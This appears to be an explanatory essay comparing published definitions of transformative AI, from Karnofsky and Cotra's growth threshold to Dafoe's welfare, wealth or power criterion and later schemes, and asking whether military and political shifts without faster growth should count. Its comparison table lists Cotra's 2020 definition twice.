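# Should shifts in military power, political control and values count when AI is called transformative?

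## What does it mean to define AI by its impact, and why is growth the usual test?

The standard definition of transformative AI is artificial intelligence that precipitates a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. It comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Researchers, grant-makers and forecasters use the term to discuss the most consequential AI that people might build, without first settling what such a system would look like. The term is still used at Coefficient Giving. Rosenfeld, in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, mentions a fund there named "Navigating Transformative AI".

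Forecasters have mostly interpreted that sentence as a threshold of economic growth. But the two revolutions also changed which peoples could conquer others, who governed, and how ordinary people lived and died. It is an open question whether such changes should also count when they come without faster growth.

### Capability and impact

Most other terms for advanced AI describe what a system can do. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perform any intellectual task a human can, and high-level machine intelligence could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. To apply one of these capability definitions, an examiner tests the system on a set of tasks and compares its results with people's.

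An impact-based definition classifies AI by its effects on the world, whereas AGI is defined by its abilities. A system can therefore meet one definition without meeting the other. Karnofsky imagines AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but lacks many other human abilities. It would be transformative without being AGI. A system that matched people at everything but was very expensive to run might be AGI and still change little.

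Karnofsky's reasons came from grant-making. Open Philanthropy judged a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply, and looked for the most extreme outcomes it could have, even unlikely ones. Whether a machine has feelings matters little to that judgement. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, gave a similar account in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She and her colleagues wanted a term for whatever could make AI progress intensely good or intensely bad, and wanted to avoid arguments over whether it would be one program or many, or whether a machine can love. Filan objected that a researcher learns very little about the program itself from such a definition. Cotra conceded this, and said that for practical strategy her colleagues pictured a deep learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, that automates enough work to speed up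 the economy.

### From a comparison to a number

Karnofsky admitted that his one-sentence definition leaves much room for judgment. The longer one he added, which also mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons, calls for judgment too, and a forecaster who wants to name a year needs a threshold. Cotra supplied one in a long study of when transformative AI might arrive, released in 2020 with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. She defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast as before, assuming people use it wherever it is profitable. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* disputes the value of the measure but calls Cotra's definition "the standard definition now". Used as the only test, it is a growth-only definition, meaning an impact-based definition whose sole criterion is faster economic growth.

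The factor of ten is modelled on the industrial revolution. According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, a summary of a later interview, growth was about 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and the industrial revolution accelerated growth tenfold. A comparable transition would multiply growth by ten again. Sceptics observe, according to the same summary, that electricity, radio, computers and the internet produced no visible upturn in the growth rate over 150 years, so none of them would come close to passing this test.

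The clause about profitable use moves the milestone closer to the day the software exists, because the software is judged by what it would do if everyone who stood to gain had adopted it. Without the clause, software capable of a tenfold acceleration would not count until it was actually in wide use, which could be delayed by government bans, the years it takes to build factories, and the decade firms may need to reorganise. In her conversation with Filan, Cotra also fixed a baseline by defining a transformative model as one that, dropped into today's world, would make the economy double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. This keeps the bar in one place even if weaker AI has already raised growth by the time the model arrives.

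The clause makes the result impossible to observe, because statisticians cannot measure what the economy would have done under full adoption. The word "profitable" also ties the test to commerce. An army or a secret police force can use software in ways that determine who governs a country without making the economy grow any faster.

The exact threshold seems to have mattered little in Cotra's forecast. She reasoned that a virtual worker, able to do remote jobs about as well, cheaply and quickly as a person, would be enough to cause the acceleration. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train roughly such a system, using the human brain as a guide. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, suggests that she would probably have used the same comparisons with the brain if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently.

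### Doubling times

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% a year, close to the world economy's recent rate, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6. Over ten years, the world economy would become about a third larger at 3% growth and reach almost fourteen times its original size at 30%. Cotra also states her threshold as a doubling time, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25 as it does now.

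Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also uses doubling times to describe the speed of AI "takeoff", the passage from AI with a small influence on the world to AI with an overwhelming one. He measures this speed using gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. He calls takeoff slow if GWP doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expects the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

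| Doubling time of output | Growth per year | Where the figure comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | roughly the recent world rate |
| 8 years | 9% | Christiano's earlier stage, before a two-year doubling |
| 4 years | 19% | Christiano's mark of a slow takeoff |
| 2.6 years | 30% | ten times the recent rate |
| 1 year | 100% | the doubling that must not come first |

Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by today's standards, since a four-year doubling means growth about six times the current rate. More abrupt accelerations have been rare. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of gross world product back to 10,000 BC for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. There was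 probably another case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but records from that period are sparse. The industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this measure.

### Why forecasters like growth

Gross world product (GWP) measures wheat, haircuts and software in a single unit, inflation-adjusted money. A forecaster who uses it does not have to decide how many vaccines offset a new weapon or a coup. Such comparisons are unavoidable in any test that counts power and welfare alongside wealth.

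The GWP series is also very long. Its early figures are rough estimates, but they let researchers compare a forecast with ten thousand years of history, as AI Impacts did. David Roodman fitted a model to similar data, and Kokotajlo reports that its median projection has GWP reaching infinity in 2047. The projection shouldn't be taken literally, and Kokotajlo thinks Roodman would agree that it shouldn't be used to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Still, other people can inspect and correct a model even if its endpoint is absurd, and no series of comparable length and simplicity exists for liberty or security.

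Economists also already have models that predict growth. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* justifies its choice of widespread automation as a milestone by citing simple models in which AI greatly speeds up world growth. A report on takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy goes further and simulates the feedback between AI research, automation and output. The simulation starts with AI that could readily take over a fifth of all cognitive work. World GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so such AI would be worth some $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable. The model can then estimate when GDP will be growing at 30% a year. It cannot estimate when AI will surpass people at persuasion or deception, as the report acknowledges.

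That report's main measure, however, is the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, rather than growth. It describes growth rates as easy to measure but warns that bottlenecks could delay AI's economic effect, perhaps for a long time. It also acknowledges that the share of automatable tasks is hard to determine in practice. Replacing growth with a measure that lags less may mean using a quantity that no statistical office collects.

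Growth figures can also settle a bet. In a written debate in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about nearly every step from better AI to a changed world, but the doubling measure gave them a specific prediction to disagree about. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that machines consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling. He mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. On that view, growth figures would give no warning, and nobody would be alive to settle the bet.

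Christiano has another reason to watch output. He expects AI slightly less powerful than the most powerful kind to bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If wealth and military force rise together, a growth threshold will also detect a shift in power, but it will fail if one rises without the other.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a faction inside the government of a large, rich country acquires AI systems that read every private message, predict which officers and officials would refuse an illegal order, and direct enough drones to replace them. Within a year it has cancelled elections and jailed its opponents, while shops and factories carry on and world output grows by 3%. The software is good at surveillance and coercion but mediocre at everything else, so growth would barely change even if people used it wherever it was profitable. This is a concentration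 of power, meaning a shift of control over a state or society to fewer people, or to AI systems, with weaker checks on them. If the faction also built its doctrines into systems that enforce them for centuries, the result could be value lock-in, in which one set of values or institutions governs for so long that later people can hardly change it.

In another country, military engineers build AI that can find all of a nuclear rival's hidden missile launchers and submarines and cut its leaders off from their forces. The government could now destroy the rival's weapons before anyone fired them, but it tells no one. The military balance, meaning the relative ability of states or other actors to defeat, deter or coerce one another by force, has shifted enormously, while GWP is the same as it would have been without the system. This secret weapon does not meet Cotra's definition because it is specialised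 and has no great commercial value. If the same software could also run the world's factories and offices, it would meet the definition even while kept locked away, because her wording assumes profitable use.

In the last case, a small group uses AI to design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic and disorder cut world output in half. Output then grows at 3% a year and takes about 23 years to regain its old level. A growth test would show a collapse followed by growth at the ordinary rate, with no acceleration. If output instead recovered within two and a half years, it would be growing at over 30% a year, and a careless forecaster might date the transformation to the rebound. A mild version of this problem occurred in the centuries after 1300, when output doubled after a long decline. AI Impacts set that episode aside as perhaps a different kind of case.

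None of the three cases passes a growth test, though most people who lived through the first or third would say that AI had transformed their world. The second might go unnoticed until the government used its advantage, but it could still be a point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, even if the damage comes later. The pandemic could be a negative transformative change, a lasting worsening of human life as large as the improvement that followed the industrial revolution, though halved output may not be bad enough or last long enough to qualify.

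A broad definition is an impact-based definition that also counts large enough changes in power, values or welfare, including harmful ones. Anyone who adopts one needs other measures alongside GWP. For military force, at least, one candidate with a long historical record is war-making capacity, the historian Ian Morris's index of how much military force the leading societies of a period could deploy.

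## Which published definitions count power and welfare as well as wealth?

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and he does not mention growth. Forecasters added the growth test later because they needed a number. Researchers in AI governance, who study how humanity can best handle the arrival of advanced AI, were also concerned with war, repression and inequality, and one of them included power and welfare in the definition.

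### Karnofsky's three descriptions

Karnofsky added a longer definition to help people judge in the future whether transformative AI had arrived. It has three descriptions, and AI that fits any of them qualifies.

Under the first, which is about science, AI qualifies if it could do all the work human scientists do to develop some other technology, without their help, and if people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition comparable to the two revolutions. The AI doesn't have to work alone in practice, and Karnofsky thought it might make faster progress with human scientists.

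Under the second, AI qualifies if it could do the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.

The third covers "surveillance, autonomous weapons, or other AI-centric technology" that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition on the same scale. It does not require output to grow faster. AI that a government used to watch and police its subjects could qualify, if it changed civilisation as deeply as farming or factories did.

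Weapons and surveillance still face a stricter test than labour. AI that could do most jobs qualifies on ability alone, before any transition has taken place. Karnofsky thought such AI would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, and would probably also fit another of his descriptions by far surpassing people in some fields. A surveillance system, however, must be advanced enough to drive a transition of the required size, and the wording doesn't make clear whether it must already have done so. The secret weapon imagined earlier, which could disarm a nuclear rival but which its owner has never used, might therefore qualify on only one reading.

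The imagined pandemic might fit neither the first nor the third description. The third does not cover it because a pathogen is not an AI-centric technology. The first covers it only if the AI could have done all the scientific work unaided, and terrorists might need much less help than that. Their AI could still meet the one-sentence definition if the pandemic changed civilisation deeply enough. Karnofsky allowed for such mismatches, saying that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

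He was also cautious about surveillance. His examples of how AI with limited abilities could be transformative include speeding up science and enabling a dramatic leap in surveillance, perhaps by reducing the labour of interpreting large amounts of data. He added only to the surveillance example that whether it would count "would depend on the details of how it played out", and he did not say which details. Presumably cheaper police work would not be enough, and the leap would have to change how people are governed so thoroughly that historians would rank it with the industrial revolution.

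Later in the same essay Karnofsky asks what else might deserve as much attention from philanthropists as AI. He lists seven developments that he considers strong candidates for being transformative in principle. Four are advances in knowledge or technology:

- a much better ability to understand and modify the human body and brain
- extremely cheap, clean energy
- radically improved manufacturing
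- a social science good enough to design institutions that change how people think and live.

The other three are global catastrophes, such as pandemics and worst-case climate change, dramatic shifts in geopolitical relations, and dramatic shifts in cultural values.

The seven developments on Karnofsky's list are alternatives to AI, so they do not extend his definition of transformative AI, but they are good evidence of how he used the word "transformative". For him, a plague, a new order among states or a change of values could each be transformative, whatever happened to economic output. He also thought that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could bring about almost any of the seven unexpectedly fast, and perhaps several at once. AI that caused a large enough shift in geopolitics or values would therefore seem to meet his one-sentence definition, though how large the shift must be remains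 open. Karnofsky remarked that a shift in geopolitics or values within twenty years was possible "for certain definitions of 'dramatic'".

### Dafoe's "or"

In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) defines transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He also quotes Karnofsky's sentence, and thinks AI will probably fit it this century if nothing interrupts development. He chose a wider definition because nobody yet knows which capabilities will have the greatest effects. People have often been slow to recognise important new capabilities. After Fleming discovered penicillin, about ten years passed before a major funder considered it worth serious investment. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, Wilbur Wright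 told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

Because the definition joins the three changes with "or", any one of them is enough. AI that moved power from one state to another, or from a public to its rulers, would qualify even if nobody became richer or poorer. A collapse in welfare counts as much as an improvement. The AI only has to be capable of leading to such changes, so a government could possess transformative AI without having used it. All three invented cases from the previous section plausibly meet this definition, although none passes a growth test. The faction that seizes a government changes who holds power, the secret weapon could shift power between states, and the engineered pandemic changes welfare.

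Dafoe does not group his examples by wealth, welfare and power, but most of them clearly fit one of the three. He writes that wealth could grow vastly, and inequality with it, both within countries and between them. For welfare, he mentions better health and well-being, and radical changes to people's job prospects and job security. On power within a country, he writes that AI could give authoritarian governments new tools of repression, or give democracies better ways to make decisions and hold officials to account.

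Dafoe writes most about power between states. He says AI could change whether a country's nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, the balance between attack and defence, how easily a crisis escalates, and how well anyone can predict which states will be strong in future. AI might also give one side new capabilities in fields such as mass persuasion, cyber operations, intelligence, and air and undersea combat. Enough of these advantages together could radically transform power. Dafoe adds that merely believing in AI's military or economic potential could lead governments to take AI development away from companies and start a heavily funded race, which would itself be a radical break with the present order.

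Dafoe used a second historical benchmark. He wrote that the changes AI might bring could rival those of "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution". The nuclear revolution is the change that nuclear weapons brought to war and to relations between great powers. Few people would measure it by its effect on world output, so Dafoe gave researchers a precedent for a transformation that consists almost entirely of a change in power. The word "even" suggests that he ranked the nuclear revolution below the industrial revolution.

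That ranking fits a footnote in which Dafoe explains how large a change he has in mind. People use "transformative" for anything from the mundane reorganisation of an industry to changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which he calls revolutionary impacts. He places his own definition between the two. He argues that a wider concept lets researchers join the broader discussion of AI's effects, most of which is not about revolutionary impacts. He adds that it helps them notice changes that start small, since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He concedes that it may also distract them from the most important impacts and dilute their efforts.

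Dafoe widened Karnofsky's concept by including more kinds of change and by accepting smaller ones. The risk of dilution comes mainly from accepting smaller changes. A researcher could count power and welfare but still require changes as large as the industrial revolution, and that milestone would be about as rare as Karnofsky's. People who object that a broad definition would let in minor events are objecting to a low threshold, which a definition based only on growth could also have.

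Dafoe writes in his introduction that experts see roughly a 10% chance within a decade, and 25% within two, of AI that could transform welfare, wealth or power on the scale of the nuclear or industrial revolution. According to a footnote, these figures come from a survey of when experts expected AI to be better than all humans at all tasks. A much narrower system that upset the nuclear balance, for example, would meet Dafoe's definition but not the survey's. The figures are therefore at best a lower bound on the probability of his broader milestone, and Dafoe warns that the respondents were not experts at forecasting.

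Dafoe later wrote a second overview, also called *AI Governance*, as the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. There he says that AI could transform welfare, wealth "and" power to an extent "greater than" the nuclear or industrial revolution. That sentence describes what may happen in the coming decades; it does not define transformative AI as requiring all three to change. He discusses the definition a few pages later, where he quotes Karnofsky's wording and his own from 2018, including its "or", and does not choose between them.

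The chapter does give a reason to expect wealth, power and welfare to change together. Dafoe treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses that leads to further inventions, like the steam engine or electricity. Such technologies make economies grow, but they also disrupt social and political arrangements that depended on the old ways of working, which shifts wealth and power between groups and countries. Many are also essential to a country's military industry. A technology of this kind that shifts power would therefore probably also meet a threshold for economic growth.

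A growth-only definition would reveal little about who had gained, however. Dafoe notes that the technological changes of the past two centuries have on the whole favoured workers and liberal institutions. He thinks this arguably depended on how much the new economies and armies needed them, and he doubts that they always will. If that need faded, output could grow quickly in a country whose citizens were losing control of their government. A growth-only definition would identify when that transformation happened but omit the loss of political control, which the citizens might care about most.

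### How large is "radical"?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) compared four definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Two were Karnofsky's one-sentence definition and Dafoe's 2018 definition. A third, from Baobao Zhang and Dafoe (2019), describes advanced AI systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". It doesn't specify the kind of impact, so power and welfare could count, but its threshold is higher than that of Dafoe's 2018 definition, which included changes of intermediate size.

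The fourth definition comes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), who calls AI transformative if it can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. This defines transformative AI by its capability, and very loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask what falls between playing a video game and outthinking humanity, and the answer could be almost anything. A system could fit Horowitz's definition without noticeably affecting power, welfare or wealth.

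Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone question what would count as a radical change under Dafoe's definition. Dafoe gives no measure, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a rigged election, a lost war or a ten-year fall in life expectancy is radical. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider the comparison to the industrial revolution more specific, but say it is still unclear what a comparable change would look like.

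They propose to separate two things that "radical" runs together. One is breadth, or how many parts of life a technology changes. The other is extremity, or how large the changes are for their time. They also require that a change be practically irreversible at every level, and a change that destroys or impairs something irreplaceable can meet that condition. On this basis they distinguish three levels:

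- *Narrowly transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could bring such change to most important aspects of life and society. The parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and one key sign would be a pervasive rise in economic productivity.
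- *Radically transformative AI* has the same breadth, and could also radically change the measures people use for human progress and well-being, or reverse social trends that had seemed irreversible. The parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone again use "radical" for the top level, but this time it applies to measures that researchers can plot over time. They graph world output and Morris's war-making capacity over about four thousand years, and both lines turn sharply upward around the industrial revolution. They treat economic growth as one measure of progress among several, alongside physical health, economic and social well-being, and how people feel about their own lives. A large enough fall in these measures would seem to count as much as a rise.

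In this scheme weapons and surveillance belong to the lowest level, below electricity. Electricity changed almost everything people do, from lighting their homes to talking over long distances, while nuclear technology mainly affected infrastructure and the military. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say the bomb fundamentally changed how great powers judge what they would lose in a conflict, but they doubt that such changes tend to spread. Domesticated plants and steam power each led to a transformation of the whole of society, but nuclear weapons do not appear to have led, at least directly, to technologies with broader effects. They expect AI-driven surveillance and swarms of armed drones to have similarly narrow effects. Surveillance might permanently change the power of the state, policing and privacy, but they say its effects fall far short of those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.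 This is a firmer verdict than Karnofsky's.

Their scheme has no level for changes that are extreme but narrow, so these share the bottom level with far milder ones. They acknowledge in a footnote that breadth and extremity do not always go together, and say they focus on cases where they do for pragmatic reasons. This may be reasonable for education or medicine, but it is a serious omission for military power, where a few weapons can decide whether a country continues to exist while factories and schools elsewhere carry on as before.

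The placement of nuclear weapons is also disputable under the definitions themselves, because all three levels depend on a technology's potential. The effects of nuclear weapons have been narrow so far largely because nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war. Such a war could destroy most important aspects of life in the countries involved and far beyond them. Judged by their potential, nuclear weapons would belong at least with electricity.

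Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly accept this kind of objection. They grant that the effects of AI surveillance could be much wider than they suggest if it produced robust authoritarianism, as could those of autonomous weapons if they led to an unprecedented great-power war. They cite Dafoe, who had described both possibilities as sources of catastrophic risk. He argued that lie detectors, sensors everywhere and autonomous weapons could shift control from the public to elites, especially leaders, and leave even democracies open to a totalitarian takeover. A power that expected AI to give its rival a decisive first strike might start a preventive war, and AI could also make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage. If Dafoe is right, some uses of AI that start in the police or the army would eventually change nearly everything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thus rank military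 and political effects low because of a prediction about how far those effects will spread, not because their definition implies that power matters less than productivity.

Another drawback of the lowest level is that a forecaster who used it as a milestone would be asking about something that may already have happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that AI which existed when they wrote could have narrowly transformative effects simply through wider use. Dafoe feared this dilution, and it is an argument for a high threshold whichever kinds of change count.

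### Separate words for power

Another way to deal with power is to leave the definition of "transformative AI" unchanged and use different terms for political and military outcomes. Matthijs Maas's review of the field's vocabulary, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, is organised along these lines. It collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts them into four classes, by whether they describe the form of a system, the technical path to it, its effects on society, or specific capabilities that would make it dangerous.

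Transformative AI falls in the class of effects on society and has six definitions. Four are Karnofsky's, Cotra's growth threshold, Horowitz's, and the middle level from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone. The other two are very general. One refers to AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", and the other to advances that could affect society in significant ways that are hard to reverse. None of the six mentions power, because Dafoe's definition is missing, and only Cotra's makes growth the sole test.

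Most of the terms for power are in the class of dangerous capabilities. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a position strong enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. *Stable totalitarianism* would be a fairly small group using AI to subjugate everyone else for a long time. The class also includes *value lock-in*. However, *general-purpose military transformation*, the slow process by which technologies such as electricity make armed forces more effective, is in the class of effects on society. That process depends partly on rising industrial productivity, so it would not be a case of power shifting without growth.

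Maas gives a practical reason for preferring terms based on capabilities. People may recognize a system as transformative only after firms are using it throughout the economy, when it is late to regulate. A definition based on a dangerous capability can mark an earlier point, when people could still act. He also warns that comparisons with historical revolutions can mislead if AI turns out to work differently. But he notes that many parallel terms for different risks may confuse the public and the officials who have to compare them.

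Separate terms suit a regulator who wants to prevent a particular outcome, but they are less useful to someone who wants a single date for when AI will have changed the world. If the date comes from a definition that counts only growth, and seizures of power go under another term, the forecast will seem to cover the most important effects of AI while omitting some of the worst. Each growth forecast would then need a second forecast to cover what it omits.

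One definition in Maas's collection, which he lists under artificial general intelligence, could serve as a compromise. It covers AI systems that bring about a transformation as profound, "in economic terms or otherwise", as a world in which cheap AI can fully replace human labour. An economic event, the replacement of labour, sets the size of the change required, but "or otherwise" allows the change itself to be political or military.

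### Economists in 2025

Economists have since taken up the term, and they consider more than growth. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) identify nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. Besides growth and innovation, they cover how income is shared, who holds the power to make decisions, geoeconomics, the spread of information, dangers to safety, people's well-being and the course of the transition itself. Geoeconomics is the use of economic means in rivalry between states, so the list covers welfare as well as power within and between countries.

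However, these are subjects that economists should study, not criteria for calling AI transformative. The same three economists organised a conference on transformative AI at Stanford in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Their introduction to the conference volume, *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, reproduces the instructions that Brynjolfsson gave to the participants. He offered as one description of transformative AI "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase he took from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. A footnote explains that this means millions of AI systems, each at least as good as the most brilliant people at almost every kind of mental work and 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Brynjolfsson asked the participants to assume that something like this exists and to work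 out what it would mean for their own fields.

That exercise defines transformative AI by ability and treats growth, power and welfare as consequences to investigate. This suits economists because they can ask whether such AI would speed up growth without making the answer true by definition. In Agrawal and colleagues' summary, several contributors found consequences that a growth figure would hide. Athey and Morton show that AI which raises productivity can still make countries that import it worse off, if workers there lose their jobs and a monopolist abroad takes the gains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets for the first time, and warn that power may become concentrated as a result. Coyle and Poquiz point out that GDP misses many of AI's benefits, such as free digital services and improvements in quality.

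But a definition by ability can exclude AI that changes power through a few narrow skills. The imagined faction's surveillance software is mediocre at most things, so it would not count as a "country of geniuses". It would meet Dafoe's definition, and it might fit Karnofsky's third description if its effects were large and lasting enough. The economists' description would exclude it, even though who holds decision-making power is one of their nine challenges.

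### The definitions compared

Few of the writers in the table say explicitly whether harm alone would meet their definition, so most entries in the column on harm are inferences from their wording.

| Definition | Year | What has to change, or what the AI must do | Does harm alone suffice? | Size required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, one sentence | 2016 | A transition of any kind | Yes, if it is large enough | The agricultural or industrial revolution |
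| Karnofsky, three descriptions | 2016 | AI that can do the work of scientists, AI that can do most jobs, or AI-centric technology such as weapons | Yes for science and for weapons; the description of jobs tests only ability | The same revolutions, or over half of 2016's jobs or wages |
| Dafoe | 2018 | Welfare, wealth or power | Yes | "Radical": more than a reorganised industry, less than the industrial revolution |
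| Horowitz | 2018 | Ability beyond a narrow task | Effects are not tested | Below superintelligence |
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2019 | Long-term impacts of any kind | Apparently yes | The industrial revolution |
| Cotra | 2020 | Growth of the world economy | No | Ten times the previous rate |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrow level | 2022 | One domain, practically irreversibly | Yes | Nuclear weapons' effect on warfare |
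| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level | 2022 | Most important aspects of life | Yes, though a key sign is higher productivity | Electricity |
| Cotra | 2020 | Growth of the world economy | No | Ten times the previous rate |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 2025 | Ability in virtually all cognitive domains | Effects are not tested | The world's brightest minds, at 10 to 100 times human speed |

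## Has power ever shifted on this scale without faster growth?

A growth threshold can detect shifts in power only if power and growth move together. The last two centuries offer considerable evidence that they do, but earlier conquests and the history of nuclear weapons are evidence against this.

### Six measures that rise together

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser examined six measures of human well-being that scholars can estimate as far back as 1000 BC: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. All six change little for most of recorded history and then improve sharply soon after 1800.

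For GDP per person, he used estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries and periods. World GDP per person stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800. It reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy was probably between about 25 and 30 years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.

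The figures for democracy come from Polity IV, a dataset that rates political regimes. By its ratings, 0.69% of people lived in a democracy in 1800, and the share later rose sharply. The ratings begin in 1800, so Muehlhauser entered zero for every earlier year. He admits this is somewhat inaccurate but is confident that earlier ratings would also have been close to zero.

Muehlhauser points out that the six measures could easily have risen and fallen independently. They moved together instead, so someone tracking only output would have dated the great change to roughly the same decades as someone tracking military force or democracy.

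However, the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Muehlhauser had no continuous data on life expectancy or poverty before modern times, so he drew slowly rising lines to represent what historians generally believe. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused most of the later improvement, an assumption he calls "quite plausibly wrong".

Muehlhauser also could not chart the measure of political freedom he would have preferred, the share of people who are not enslaved. He changed his mind several times about whether it would have turned upward at the same time as his other measures. Serfdom replaced slavery in much of northern Europe centuries before steam-powered factories, but slavery flourished in the Islamic world during the same period, and many forms of serfdom were arguably not much freer. The global movement against slavery began in Britain between about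 1800 and 1840, which fits the pattern of the other measures much better. He ran out of time to settle the question, so the best candidate for a measure of political control that shifted without faster growth remains untested.

### Morris's index of military force

Only war-making capacity bears directly on military power. Morris designed this index to compare the destructive power of societies that never met in battle. He considered how many fighters a society could field, the range and force of their weapons, how many of them it could deploy and how fast, its defences and its supplies. He combined these with rougher judgements of morale, leadership and the ability to learn. He started from the battle simulation rules of war-gamers, who had been quantifying such qualities since the late nineteenth century.

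Morris scored the most developed region, or "core", of Western and of Eastern civilisation in each period. The Western core was the Persian Empire in 400 BC, for example, and the United States in 2000. He gave the West in 2000 the maximum of 250 points and worked backwards. He judged Western forces to be fifty times as powerful in 2000 as in 1900, and ten times as powerful in 1900 as in 1800. He calls the factor of fifty a "guesstimate" and thinks a hundred is just as plausible.

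| Year | World GDP per person (1990 international dollars) | War-making capacity, West | War-making capacity, East |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 90 to 200 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 1700 | 90 to 200 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1800 | 90 to 200 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1900 | 679 | 5 | 1 |
| 2000 | 6,539 | 250 | 12.5 |

Muehlhauser uses the index as a proxy for technology in general. A society that can fly bombs to the other side of the world within hours can also fly people and goods there. One that can mass-produce chemical and biological weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin too, or soon will be able to. Records of war are unusually good and, unlike a count of patents, the index means roughly the same thing over thousands of years. The index also leaves out knowledge that nobody can use yet. Maxwell's equations gave people little new power until engineers used them to develop electrical technology.

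As a proxy for technology, the index can show that industrial societies are far ahead of all earlier ones. Morris could double or halve any score from before 1800 without changing that result. Muehlhauser claims little more for the index. It cannot show how widely people shared the benefits of technology, or whether a society that was good at war was backward in medicine.

The index is weaker evidence that growth can stand in for power. Morris considered the wider economy when he set the scores, so some of the agreement with GDP is built in. More importantly, the index measures how much force the leading societies had, whereas the military balance depends on how they compared with their rivals. Morris puts the West's lead over the East in 2000 at 20 to 1, but scores by the war-game designer James Dunnigan imply only about 3 to 1 or 5 to 1. Both estimates fit a steep rise since 1800, but they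 describe very different balances of power.

Historians also dispute the larger project the index belongs to. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz reviewed one of Morris's books and found it unpersuasive on most of its key points. He considers one of its boldest claims to be that anyone can meaningfully quantify "social development", Morris's term for a society's ability to get things done.

If one accepts the scores anyway, the balance between West and East changed earlier than the totals suggest. The West's lead was 1.3 to 1 in 1500, about 4 to 1 in 1800 and 5 to 1 in 1900. Most of the relative shift before the twentieth century therefore came before GDP growth sped up, though it is too small to see on a chart that runs up to 250 points. These ratios are based on rough guesses, and the Eastern score for 1900 is Japan's, which had rebuilt its forces on Western lines.

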